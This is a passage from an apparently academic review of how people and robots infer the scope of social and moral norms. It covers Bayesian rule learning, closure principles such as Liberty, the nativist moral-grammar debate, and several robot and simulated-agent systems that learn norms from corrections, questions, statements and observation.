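Nichols and colleagues set out to replace two other explanations with this one. In the first, emotions trigger the judgments that depart from utilitarianism, which would judge Mina and Tom by the outcome alone. In the second, the distinctions come from an innate moral grammar. If the size principle is right, a learner with no special feelings about doors and no innate moral rules would still learn to treat Mina and Tom differently.

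### Why one example should not be enough

In the greenhouse calculation, a learner who starts with equal priors gives the act-based rule a probability of only 75% after one example. This doesn't fully explain why participants readily inferred an act-based rule from a single violation, unless the likelihood ratio was much larger than 3 to 1.

Every open door gives many people a chance to walk past it, so a busy garden might have 600 failures to shut the door instead of 40. The ratio would then be 620 to 20, or 31 to 1, and one example would make the learner 97% confident. But failures to act are also harder to notice. If the older member notices every opening but only one in ten of the 40 failures, she sees 20 violations under the act-based rule and 24 under the consequence-based one. The ratio is then 1.2 to 1, and one example makes the learner only 55% confident. Someone reading about an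 unfamiliar rule can't know these numbers.

The way people teach weakens the evidence further. Partington and colleagues propose that teachers prefer information that is relevant and concise, which sometimes means saying "Don't do *A*". A gardener who cares only about the heat might still say "don't open the door", because the full rule takes longer to state. If teachers would mention only the act whether or not the rule also covers omissions, hearing only about acts doesn't help the learner tell whether it does.

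There is also some doubt about whether people follow the size principle. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* describes an experiment by the psychologist Endress, in which people heard triplets of spoken syllables where the last two were the same. The narrow rule was "the last two match" and the wide one was "any sequence of human syllables". Participants then chose between monkey calls that followed the matching pattern and human syllables in which the first two matched instead. They preferred the human syllables, which Endress took as evidence against the size principle. Frank, whose model he was criticising, replied that they simply preferred speech to monkey calls. According to the review, the issue is unsettled. Frank's reply seems reasonable, because the narrowest rule that fits the training examples is "human syllables whose last two match", and neither option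 satisfied it.

### Learning what rules are usually like

Ayars and Nichols suggest that the missing support comes from the prior. Most rules people learn are act-based, so people come to expect that a new rule will be act-based too. This kind of general expectation is called an overhypothesis, a term the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in 1955.

A small model shows how this could work. Suppose a learner doesn't know what share of the garden's rules are act-based and considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. After learning n rules, of which k were act-based, the learner should expect the next one to be act-based with probability

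(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Seeing three act-based rules raises the learner's probability that a new rule is act-based from 1/2 to 4/5, and seeing three consequence-based rules lowers it to 1/5. The learner then sees Mina's case, which favours the act-based rule by 3 to 1.

| Rules learned earlier | Probability that the next rule is act-based | The same after Mina's case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
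| Three act-based | 80% | 92% |
| One consequence-based | 33% | 60% |
| Three consequence-based | 20% | 43% |

After learning eighteen rules, all act-based, the learner would be 95% sure that the next one was act-based too, before seeing any example of it. Even a young child plausibly knows eighteen such rules ("don't hit", "don't spill", "don't draw on the wall"). One example is then enough, because the learner needs it mainly to find out which outcome the rule concerns.

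Ayars and Nichols tested whether the rules people have just learned change what they expect of the next one. In the first study, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based rules, followed by a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new one prohibited allowing an outcome. This comparison can't show which group's expectations had changed, since both had some training. In the second study, participants learned either one consequence-based rule or three, and those who had learned three were more likely to think the new rule was consequence-based, as the table predicts.

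The third study concerned accidents. Participants saw examples of laws that were either act-based or accident-based. Accident-based laws impose strict liability, so a person can break them without intending to. Participants who had read about the accident-based laws were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents. People therefore seem to learn more than one feature of a rule in this way.

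The results support the claim that people form overhypotheses about rules, but they fit the simplest version of the account badly. Suppose an adult has learned 100 rules, 90 of them act-based. The formula gives 89% for the next rule, and three new consequence-based rules lower it only to 87%. After a case like Mina's, the difference would be about one percentage point, which an ordinary experiment would almost certainly miss. Three rules did change participants' judgments, so participants were probably not pooling them with every rule they had learned before. They may keep one expectation about rules in general and another, much easier to change, about the rules of a particular place. That would be sensible, because the rules of one garden are likely to resemble each other. Or participants may have been learning about the experiment, and guessed that the researcher's fourth rule would be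 like the other three.

The overhypothesis also assumes that most rules really are act-based. May points out that people often wrong each other by omission, when they leave debts unpaid, emails unanswered or dishes unwashed, or forget birthdays. Any theory of moral learning has to explain the rules against these omissions too, but they aren't straightforwardly consequence-based. The norm of paying one's debts requires the debtor to act, and it doesn't require anyone to make sure that other people pay theirs. If these rules count as a third kind, the rest may well be mostly act-based. Nichols thinks that central parts of our moral systems are good at helping us reach common goals, and as May explains the argument, act-based rules have the advantage of being easy to follow and enforce. In the garden, one person breaks "don't open the door" each time it is opened, whereas a dozen people could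 break "don't let the door stand open" by walking past, and somebody would have to find out who they were.

### Acts that no rule mentions

Nobody in the garden has said anything about leaving the door open. A learner could therefore clear Tom without comparing sizes, by relying on a closure principle. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) consider two such principles, Liberty, which permits any act that no rule expressly forbids, and Residual Prohibition, which forbids any act that no rule expressly permits.

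Nichols and Gaus predicted that learners would choose between the two by considering why a teacher had picked those particular rules. Suppose a teacher gives a complete list of rules, all of them prohibitions. If everything unmentioned were forbidden anyway, the list would only repeat the default, so a helpful teacher would write it only if the default was Liberty. By the same argument, a list of only permissions makes sense only under Residual Prohibition. Across several experiments, participants did infer Liberty from prohibitions and Residual Prohibition from permissions.

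*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test and added obligations. In the study, 120 adults read about a farm with four barns, where all the mice are supposed to follow "The Rules of Mice". An older mouse teaches the only two rules in the rule book, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. Depending on the participant's group, the rules permitted, forbade or required mice to visit these barns. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, whether it was permissible, obligatory or forbidden for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn.

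| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn obligatory | Green barn forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 2.36 | 1.52 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 1.32 | 2.68 |

The first two rows show that the default depends strongly on the kind of rule and on whether the learner sees a list of rules or a set of examples. On the island, people who saw four ribbon-wearers marked as violators usually concluded that at least some other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule too. On the farm, people who read that two barns were off limits concluded that the third was fine. If a list of rules is complete, leaving out the green barn implies that it is allowed, whereas people don't expect four examples to include every violator.

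Obligations gave a less clear result. The average rating for permissibility, 4.02, was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, although participants did tend to deny that the green barn was forbidden. The argument about teachers helps to explain this. "Mice must visit the red barn" tells the learner something new under either default, so it doesn't indicate which default the teacher had in mind. A pair of one permission and one prohibition is similarly ambiguous, because each default makes one of the two rules redundant. Nichols and Gaus found that people given such a pair still tended to infer Liberty. Adults therefore seem to have some prior preference for Liberty when the teacher's choice of rules doesn't favour either default. This tendency was weaker when the act might be harmful, which is sensible because the learner could be wrong about the default.

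Young children tend to give the opposite answer. Stegall and colleagues gave 103 children aged 4 to 6 a simpler version that used the words "okay", "not okay" and "have to". After two permissions, 23 of 34 children said it was not okay for Marky to enter the green barn, a result just short of statistical significance. After two obligations, 23 of 33 said the same, the opposite of what adults tended to say. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said the green barn was okay, but this result came mainly from the older children. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which tested 115 adults and 120 children of the same ages, found that children who had learned prohibitions gave restrictive answers until age 5.

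Stegall and colleagues note that the younger children may be strict about norms, or may confuse what one ought to do with what one can do. The children might instead say no to any question about an unfamiliar barn. Such a child would say that Marky may not go in and that he doesn't have to, which is what most children in the permission and obligation groups said. Asking whether Marky would be in trouble for going in could separate strictness from a habit of saying no, because a strict child would say yes. The adults' preference for Liberty may also be partly cultural. Stegall and colleagues suspect that people in societies with stricter norms would be more likely to read an obligation as a limit on everything else.

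But closure principles can't explain all of the results on acts and omissions. Someone who applied Liberty strictly after a single violation would permit every act except the one in the example. The participants in the 2016 experiments extended the rule to other acts and excluded only failures to prevent an outcome. So they must have had some idea of what a rule could be about before they applied any default.

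### Innate grammar or learning?

Nativists argue that this prior idea is part of human nature. The legal scholar John Mikhail, who co-wrote the barn study, holds that people have an innate moral grammar, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky holds that they have an innate grammar for language. *Early ethics* lists three of its principles: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm by physical contact is worse than the same harm without it, and harm done on purpose as a means to a goal is worse than harm as a side effect. On this view, the principles evolved because they strengthened cooperation and regulated conflict. Mikhail also includes a closure principle in the grammar.

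Nativists argue, in part, that children get too little evidence to learn such distinctions. People have distinguished doing from allowing after a single example that fit both rules equally well. The overhypothesis experiments don't refute the nativists' case, because a person born expecting act-based rules could still revise that expectation after meeting three rules of the other kind.

The nativists' more fundamental objection is that the learning account takes for granted the hypotheses it chooses among. Mina's case also fits "don't open the door before noon", "don't open the door with your left hand" and "Mina must not open the door". Like the rule that covers only the four marked Glerks, these are narrower than the rule people infer, so the size principle should favour them. But learners seldom consider such rules. They sort cases by who caused what, whether that person meant to, and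 whether that person could have prevented it. Learners can use statistics to choose between two candidate rules, but something else has to supply the candidates, and nativists say the moral grammar does.

Learning theorists have a fairly good answer to the first argument. A child who learns a new rule from one example has usually learned many other rules already, and the calculation above suggests that a couple of dozen would be enough to learn the bias from. The experiments with adults show that the bias can be learned, but they don't show that people actually acquired it that way, because an innate expectation could also shift. The two accounts make different predictions about children who know very few rules, or who grow up with mostly consequence-based ones. If those children had the same bias as everyone else, that would be strong evidence against the overhypothesis account.

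There is some evidence of this kind for closure principles. If Liberty were an innate default, we would expect it to appear early, but the youngest children in the barn studies were the least inclined towards it. This is some evidence against an innate principle of Liberty, but it is not decisive, because an innate capacity can mature late and those children may just have been saying no. In their joint 2023 barn paper, Mikhail and Nichols conclude that adults and children "rationally learn closure principles consistent with deontic logic", the logic of permission and obligation.

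The objection about hypotheses is harder to answer, and learning theorists should probably concede part of it. The size principle and overhypotheses don't explain where the concepts of causing, allowing and intending come from. But a child needs those concepts to understand any behaviour, including whether someone dropped a cup or threw it, so they don't amount to a grammar specific to morality, whether they are innate or learned. A preference for simple rules could then remove many of the odd candidates, since "before noon" and "with your left hand" are additional conditions. It would not decide between "don't open the door" and "don't let the door stand open", which are about equally simple, so the size principle would still be needed there. To defend a specifically moral grammar, a nativist would have to find a distinction that people draw in moral rules but could not have built from these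 general concepts. May suggests that it would also count against Nichols's account if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them.

May observes that both sides can say people have act-based rules because these rules help large groups cooperate. They disagree about whether evolution or teaching passes the rules on. This disagreement matters most for how easily people can change. If people learn a norm's scope by statistical inference, new evidence should be able to widen it, and Nichols draws this hopeful conclusion about moral progress. But May doubts that such inferences explain much of the progress so far. American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades and across many age groups, and he doesn't think anyone was simply telling heterosexual adults that "love thy neighbor" had a wider scope than they had assumed. Many of them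 had a daughter or a friend who came out, and they could not go on accepting her while rejecting other gay people.

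## A robot that learns ownership rules from corrections and explanations

A robot gets its candidate rules from its designers, while nativists and learning theorists disagree about where people get theirs. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes an early example, a two-armed robot called Baxter that learned which actions were forbidden on which people's belongings.

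Suppose a robot reaches for a mug to take it to the sink, and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan and colleagues note that the robot can learn from this remark that the mug belongs to Casey, that it should not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The reason suggests a general rule. If the person says only "don't", the robot has to find the rule itself, and the mug's colour or its place on the table could explain the correction just as well as its owner.

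The robot stores each rule as an act plus the conditions under which that act is forbidden. For example, `forbid trash if ownedBy any` forbids throwing away anything that belongs to someone the robot knows. Conditions can also depend on an object's colour or the area it is in. The designers built the robot to treat any act that no rule forbids as allowed, which is the default that Nichols and Gaus call Liberty.

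A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, but the robot can keep several rules for the same act. It could therefore represent BMTA's rule about eating, which no single rule of this kind can express, as three rules: no eating by passengers, no eating without permission and no eating on a moving bus. It also keeps a list of verdicts on particular objects, so someone can let it handle all of Blake's things except a favourite pencil.

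### From the first correction to a general rule

When someone forbids an act on an object, the robot starts from a rule without conditions, such as "never pick anything up". It then searches for conditions that exclude as many allowed objects as possible while keeping the forbidden object covered. When someone allows an act, the robot looks for rules that wrongly forbid it. From each, it removes a part that contains the allowed object and as few forbidden objects as possible. If the best candidate still makes too many errors, the robot doesn't adopt it.

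In one demonstration, the robot already knew who owned the blocks in front of it. A person forbade it to pick up a block belonging to Tan, whom the robot knew as Xuan, then two more owned blocks, and then allowed it to pick up an unowned one. Suppose the blocks were as follows (the colours, the places and the owners of the second and third blocks are invented):

| Block | Colour | Place | Owner | Picking it up |
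|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | left | Xuan | forbidden |
| Second | blue | left | Jake | forbidden |
| Third | red | right | Xuan | forbidden |
| Fourth | red | left | nobody | allowed |

After the first block, "never pick anything up" makes no errors, because the robot has not seen an allowed block yet. "No red blocks" and "none of Xuan's blocks" make no errors either. Tan and colleagues do not say how the robot breaks such ties. If it prefers the shortest rule, it will refuse to pick up anything, and the second and third blocks won't change that.

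The fourth block is allowed, so the robot must add an exception to its rule that covers this block. Exempting all red blocks would also permit the first and third blocks, which are forbidden, and exempting everything on the left would permit the first and second. Exempting everything that isn't Xuan's would permit Jake's block. Exempting unowned blocks permits none of the forbidden ones and leaves the rule `forbid pickUp if ownedBy any`. Ownership is the only single property that separates the allowed block from all three forbidden ones. In the demonstration, the robot arrived at this rule and then refused to pick up another of Tan's blocks, on which it had received no verdict.

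The preference for short rules matters even here. The robot could also cut out "red and not Xuan's", which would leave two rules: no blocks that aren't red, and none of Xuan's. These rules fit all four verdicts, but they would let the robot take a red block of Jake's and stop it from taking an unowned blue one. If all three forbidden blocks had been Xuan's, "owned by anyone" and "owned by Xuan" would have been equally short and fitted the verdicts equally well.

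This learner does not use the size principle. It counts a rule's errors and ignores how many other objects the rule covers, so repeated prohibitions do not favour a narrow rule. With four marked Glerks and no exempt Hibble, it would not favour the Glerks-only rule. It needs allowed cases, and in one of the experiments below it gets them by treating every uncorrected act as permitted. That works when a simulated teacher catches every mistake, but with a bus driver who objects to one violation in five, the learner would record the other four as permitted.

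### Rules about owners when the owner is uncertain

The robot stores the probability that each person owns each object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than one, since people share things. If Alexis is the only person around and the robot is 75% sure that a wallet is hers, the rule against throwing away owned things applies to the wallet with strength 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that strength exceeds a threshold its user has set. The robot also uses these probabilities when it learns rules, so if someone allows it to throw the wallet away, that counts as 0.75 of an error against the rule.

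A known rule can also help to identify an owner. Suppose the robot assigns a 30% chance to a mug being Alexis's, and its only rule forbids throwing away owned things. Someone then forbids it to throw the mug away. The prohibition has probability 1 if the mug is hers and 0.3 overall, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she owns it rises to 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. But if the mug is red and the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, the prohibition has probability 1 whether or not she owns the mug, so the probability that she owns it stays at 0.3.

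The robot shouldn't be certain after one prohibition, because the calculation assumes that it already knows every relevant rule. An unexpected prohibition could mean that the object has an unknown owner or that there is a rule the robot hasn't learned. Ideally, Tan and colleagues would have weighed these explanations with a prior over rules, but they had no principled way to specify one. Instead, the robot revises its rules only if more than 10% of the verdicts it has received conflict with them. With 20 verdicts, it would take three conflicts to start a search for new rules.

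The robot estimates who owns an unclaimed object from the object's position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. Later systems have richer ways of inferring owners, but they don't learn what other people may do with the objects. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model each family member's role and a history of who had used what, and had it ask about objects when it was unsure. In a simulated home with 34 objects, it named exactly the right owners for 98.8% of them. A simple rule that assigns each object to its last user got 58.8% right, with a perfect score on objects that only one person used and 11.1% on shared ones. But the language model needed about 28 questions to reach its score, and without questions it got only 57.4%. The roles and usage history mainly reduced the number of questions it needed. The system in *COOL* (Huber,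 Hammele and Pirk, 2026) asks no questions and infers owners from long observation. It answered every ownership question correctly in one benchmark, a synthetic day in an office.

### How many examples the robot needed

Tan and colleagues tested rule learning in simulation with 20 coloured blocks, five belonging to each of three people and five to nobody. The robot had to learn three rules: don't throw away owned things, don't pick up the second person's things, and don't collect red things. It received verdicts on some of the blocks and then predicted what was forbidden. The last column gives the score a robot would get by memorising its verdicts and allowing everything else, assuming that the scores cover all 20 blocks.

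| Blocks with a verdict | Accuracy, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain | Memorising only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 78.7% | 76.1% | 69% |
| 10 of 20 | 94.5% | 84.2% | 79% |
| 20 of 20 | 99.5% | 88.9% | 100% |

When the robot knew who owned what, ten verdicts were enough for it to generalise well, and the rules it learned meant roughly the same as the true ones. With only five verdicts, or when it was unsure who owned what, it often learned rules with a different meaning that still predicted more than three-quarters of the verdicts. Accurate predictions about a table of blocks are therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned the right scope.

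In another experiment, the robot started with no rules or known owners and had to throw away everything it was allowed to, while the simulated teacher corrected each mistake. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot that assumes everything is allowed. When the task was to collect the blocks, it again averaged 6.3 mistakes, compared with 8.75 for the other robot.

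A spoken explanation can replace several of these corrections. Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff* describes a session in which Tan played with only the red blocks and then told the robot to throw away everything on the table. When it reached for a red block, Tan said, "That's mine." The robot then cleared away everything except the red blocks. It had inferred from the remark that Tan owned that block, that it should not throw that block away, and that the same rule applied to Tan's other belongings. It had also guessed that the other red blocks were Tan's.

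The robot needed only one remark when it was given an explanation, but four verdicts in the demonstration without one. This at most suggests that explanations help, because the two cases differed in other ways. The remark taught a rule about one person's things, while the verdicts taught a rule about everyone's, and the robot knew the owners beforehand only in the second case. A proper test would teach two robots the same rule and explain it to only one of them, but Tan and colleagues don't report such a test.

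In the session with the red blocks, colour was a surface feature of the norm but useful evidence about the owner, which was the core feature. A robot with the rule "never throw away red blocks" would have cleared the table in exactly the same way. The difference appeared later, when Jake Brawer asked for one of Tan's blocks to be thrown away. The robot refused because the block was Tan's, but obeyed once Brawer claimed it as his own. With a rule about colour, it would have refused both times. (It also seems to take anyone's word about who owns what.)

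The robot narrows a spoken rule if necessary but never widens it. If it hears "Don't touch my stuff!" and already knows that it may touch some of the speaker's things, it adds conditions until the rule fits. It doesn't conclude that it should leave everybody's things alone. Tan and colleagues argue that speakers leave out details that the context supplies, but would say so if they meant something more general. Such a learner would keep the "no food" rule on the bus and add an exception for bottled water if it saw that water was allowed.

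### Asking in every new place

A robot can also ask what is allowed before it does anything wrong. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove the humanoid robot Pepper through ten places on a university campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each place, Pepper guessed the kind of room, and a person confirmed or corrected the guess. Pepper then asked up to three yes/no questions about whether an act was allowed there, choosing at random from six acts, such as walking or talking loudly.

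Pepper stored the answers as intervals, a representation from Sarathy and colleagues. A first "no" gave [0, 0] and a first "yes" gave [1, 1], so a single answer left no uncertainty. For example, Pepper learned in the first library that it was not allowed to talk quietly. When it learned that it was allowed to in the second, the interval widened from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

That certainty was premature. Six acts in five kinds of room make 30 combinations, and Pepper could ask at most 30 questions. The published results cover 24 combinations, and six of these have wider intervals, which required conflicting answers. Pepper therefore seems to have asked about those six twice and the other 18 once, so every repeated question got a different answer. The experimenter based the answers on earlier studies of norms, so the conflicts may reflect real differences of opinion. One "yes" and one "no" also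 produced [0, 0.5] in some rooms and [0.5, 1] in others, presumably depending on which answer came first.

Pepper asks about one act in one kind of room, so it doesn't have to infer a rule's scope. But it also can't discover that the scope differs from the one in its question. If the first library was a silent reading room and the second had a floor for group work, Pepper would record only that libraries are ambiguous. Well-chosen questions could separate such conditions one by one, as with the bus driver's pie, but Pepper can't represent these conditions and picks its questions at random.

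### Combining conflicting statements

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) also uses belief intervals, but the intervals start wide and narrow as evidence comes in. The system reads sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus" and extracts an act, a place and one of three verdicts: obligatory, optional or impermissible. It gives that verdict a weight, called a mass, of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, because it treats no speaker as completely reliable. An act is permissible if it is obligatory or optional.

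The lower end of the interval, called belief, is the mass that supports a claim. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the mass that contradicts it. If a bus driver says "You may eat on the bus", the interval for "eating is permissible" is 0.9 to 1. Then a friend says "You should not eat on the bus". The system multiplies the masses of the two statements in every combination:

- 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for "optional" with "impermissible", a contradiction that the system discards
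- 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "optional"
- 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "impermissible"
- 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 uncommitted

Dividing by the 0.19 that is left gives about 0.47 for each verdict and 0.05 uncommitted. The new interval for "permissible" is therefore 0.47 to 0.53. Olson and Forbus continue the example with three more statements, and the same calculation gives these intervals:

| Statement about eating on the bus | Interval for "permissible" afterwards |
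|---|---|
| Driver: "You may" | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Friend: "You should not" | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Another friend: "Do not" | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| Stranger: "You should" | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| Sign: "You can" | about 0.52 |

The interval is now less than 0.01 wide, although the speakers still disagree, because its width measures how much mass remains uncommitted. A narrow interval around one half therefore means there is plenty of contradictory evidence. The estimates also change a lot. The sign alone raises the belief from 0.15 to 0.52, because the system weights every statement equally, whether it comes from a driver, a friend or a sign.

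The driver and the friends may not actually disagree. The driver may have been talking about a sealed sandwich and the friends about hot food. InterCity's rule allows the first and discourages the second, so all three could be right. The system merges their statements because they share an act and a place, so it treats a difference in scope as uncertainty about the verdict. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) takes another approach, letting a speaker's later statement defeat what the system inferred from an earlier one. This makes sense when someone has changed their mind or added an exception, but it wouldn't reveal that two people had different kinds of food in mind.

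Olson and Forbus tested their system on 100 sentences that expressed norms or common behaviour and 135 that did neither, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all 100 and wrongly accepted four of the other 135. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had read, 47 on what people should do and 47 on what they usually do. These tests show that the system stores what people tell it and distinguishes "people sometimes steal" from "you should not steal". They don't test whether it can apply a norm to a case that nobody mentioned.

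### Rules the robot has no words for

Tan and colleagues point out that "Don't touch my stuff!" may apply only "while I'm using it". Suppose this is the rule for Alexis's mug, and the robot has conditions for owner, colour and area but none for being in use. Someone forbids it to take the mug while Alexis is drinking and allows it to do so afterwards. The robot can't distinguish these two cases, so no rule it can express fits both verdicts, and more corrections would not help.

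The problem can get worse if another condition happens to fit the verdicts. Perhaps Alexis always drinks at her desk and leaves her empty mug by the sink. The robot could then learn "don't pick up Alexis's mugs at the desk", which would match every verdict until she drinks her tea by the sink. The designers could add a condition for whether a mug is in use, but every added condition lets more rules fit the same few cases.

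The robot's rules also can't specify whom they apply to. The robot learns only what it may do itself, so it can't represent a rule that lets Tan throw away a block but forbids Brawer to. Tan and colleagues leave this to future work, along with borrowing and learning from how people treat each other's things without being corrected. Matthias Scheutz, who was not involved in the study, told Science News that it was an open question whether the approach would scale to more realistic settings. A larger vocabulary doesn't remove the limits on what a rule can express. Olson and Forbus's system draws on a large database of everyday acts and places, but a norm's context in it is a single location, so it can't represent "hot food at rush hour".

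Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, combine rule induction with examples of expert driving in a traffic simulator. One part of the system, the learner, discovers by trial and error how to reach a goal. When it prefers a move that no expert made, Symplex treats the move as forbidden, and a rule-induction program called ACUITY turns such moves into a readable rule. The system then penalizes the learner for breaking the rule, and the cycle repeats. The simulated car learned to stay on the road and stop at red lights, though Deane and Ray give no figures for how quickly or reliably it learned.

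Because breaking a rule only adds a penalty, the car can break one when it has to. Deane and Ray added a pothole to the road, along with new expert examples. Symplex learned a rule against driving into the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the older rule, so the car briefly left the road to get past. Symplex had learned only that leaving the road carried a smaller penalty than driving into a pothole, not that leaving the road is allowed at potholes. A person can make the exception explicit by steering ACUITY towards rules that mention the pothole. But the vocabulary must already include a condition called `beforePothole`, and someone would have to add another condition for a fallen tree.

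## Watching a community: Bayesian rule learning in a simulated society

Tan's robot learned ownership rules because people told it when it had gone wrong. Newcomers often get no corrections and can only watch, which makes prohibitions especially hard to learn. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists how to detect prohibitions without enforcement among its research questions. One approach is to look for people who pass up something they want. If a hungry person walks past a free apple, or a tired one carries a tray across a large room, a norm may be the reason.

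### Norms as shared constraints

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) begins with a visitor in a foreign cafeteria. One customer carries a tray to a return station at the far end of the room, though no instructions are posted. The customer may like returning trays or may be following a norm. A second customer leaves without returning their tray, and a third loudly scolds them for it.

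Tan and Ong propose that people explain such scenes by desires, which belong to individuals, and norms, which constrain everyone in the same setting. Observing several people is therefore more informative than observing one person several times. Suppose that one customer in five always returns the tray if there is no norm, and four in five do if there is one. A single return favours the norm by 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Returns by three different customers favour it by 4³, or 64 to 1. Three returns by the same customer still favour it by only 4 to 1, because the first return already showed that this customer returns trays.

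How much effort the detour takes also matters. If the station were next to the exit, perhaps eight in ten customers would use it without a norm, and nine in ten would use it with one. A return would then favour the norm by only 9 to 8.

To test whether people reason in this way, Tan and Ong showed 200 people in the United States two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table while Casey watches, and Casey either asks Bailey to return it or stays silent. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street where Darcy can see. Some participants rated how likely the norm was, what the characters probably wanted, and how they would act given a particular desire and norm. Tan and Ong put the averages of these ratings into Bayes' rule and compared the results with the judgments of other participants, who had seen what the characters did.

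The judgments moved in the direction Bayes' rule predicts. Participants thought the norm was less likely when Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. It is less clear how people think norms affect behaviour. Tan and Ong compared three models, plus two that left out either norms or desires. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' judgments.

| What the model assumes | Returning trays | Littering |
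|---|---|---|
| Norms change desires and also affect actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Only desires matter | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Only norms matter | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong prefer the first model, and the participants' separate ratings support it. Participants thought that a norm would make Bailey more likely to want to return the tray, and also more likely to return it whether or not Bailey wanted to. But in the tray story this model did no better than the one with desires alone, so the claim that people need both norms and desires to make accurate inferences rests mainly on the littering story. Tan and Ong accept that the tray results are hard to interpret, and suggest that participants may have had different models in mind.

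Before anyone had acted, many participants were also already sure that the norm existed, so compliance could raise their confidence only slightly. They read the norm in full ("People should return their trays after eating"), so they had to judge only whether it existed. A visitor to a real cafeteria would also have to work out whether it applied to staff, or to someone who had only bought a coffee.

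### Sixty-eight candidate rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, give this harder task to an artificial newcomer, which joins a simulated society with apple orchards, a river and marked territories. Agents gain a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster where there are more of them, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent's appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Three experienced agents, one in each role, follow five norms. The newcomer watches them and receives no instructions or penalties.

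The newcomer considers 68 candidate rules. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain result, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds more than 30% of the river polluted must clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Tan generated the list by combining such conditions, so the duty to clean the river appears 21 times, once for each pairing of the three roles with seven pollution levels from 30% to 60%.

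By choosing among these rules, the newcomer works out a norm's scope, such as who has to clean the river and how dirty it has to be first. The list's obligations to clean and to pay name a role, but its prohibitions apply to every agent, so the newcomer could not learn that only farmers must keep off other people's land.

For each candidate, the newcomer works out how an agent would behave if that rule were the only norm. It knows that agents want apples and dislike effort, so it can plan on their behalf. A prohibition subtracts 1 from the value of a forbidden move. An obligation, once triggered, makes the agent stop collecting apples and pursue the required goal, which is worth 1. This planning gives each available action a value, Q, and the newcomer turns the values into probabilities:

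P(action | rule) ∝ e^Q

Agents are therefore more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The newcomer then compares these predictions with what the agents do and updates its belief in each rule by Bayes' rule.

A full Bayesian learner would have to consider every set of rules that might be in force together. With 68 candidate rules, there are 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, such sets. Oldenburg and Tan avoid this by updating the probability of each rule separately, as if the rules were independent. This makes the calculation feasible but causes some of the errors described below.

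### One update with numbers

Suppose a farmer is next to an apple on someone else's territory and can take it or walk on. The newcomer is considering the rule "don't take apples from other people's territory". The calculation below uses Oldenburg and Tan's rewards and costs but looks only one step ahead, whereas their agents look up to 20.

| | Value of taking the apple | Value of walking on | Probability of walking on |
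|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| The rule holds | 1 − 0.01 − 1 = −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Each rule starts with a probability of 0.05. If the farmer walks on, the newcomer's new probability for the rule is

0.05 × 0.50 / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.27) ≈ 0.09

Each further apple that an agent leaves alone multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86. The probability passes 0.95 after ten such apples. If the farmer takes the first apple instead, the probability drops from 0.05 to about 0.035.

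A violation is only weak evidence against the rule here, because the penalty just cancels out the value of the apple, so even an agent who accepts the rule would take the apple half the time. If the newcomer assumed a penalty of 5, one taken apple would divide the odds that the rule holds by about 40, and one ignored apple would multiply them by about 3.7. How much a learner can conclude from a single case therefore depends on how strictly it thinks people follow their norms.

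The newcomer obeys a rule only once the rule's probability reaches 0.95. In other experiments, agents picked a set of rules at random, in proportion to their beliefs, followed it for a while and then picked again. A threshold is safer if breaking a norm is the main worry, but a newcomer that is 94% sure of a rule will still ignore it.

### What the newcomer learned in 300 steps

The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps they cite for "model-free" learners, which acquire habits by trial and error without representing rules. But the newcomer also adopted many rules that were not among the five. The first two figures in each row below are averages from the experiment. The last column is approximate because it comes from dividing those averages.

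| Steps | Share of the five norms adopted | Share of adopted rules that were among the five | Other rules adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% | 1 |
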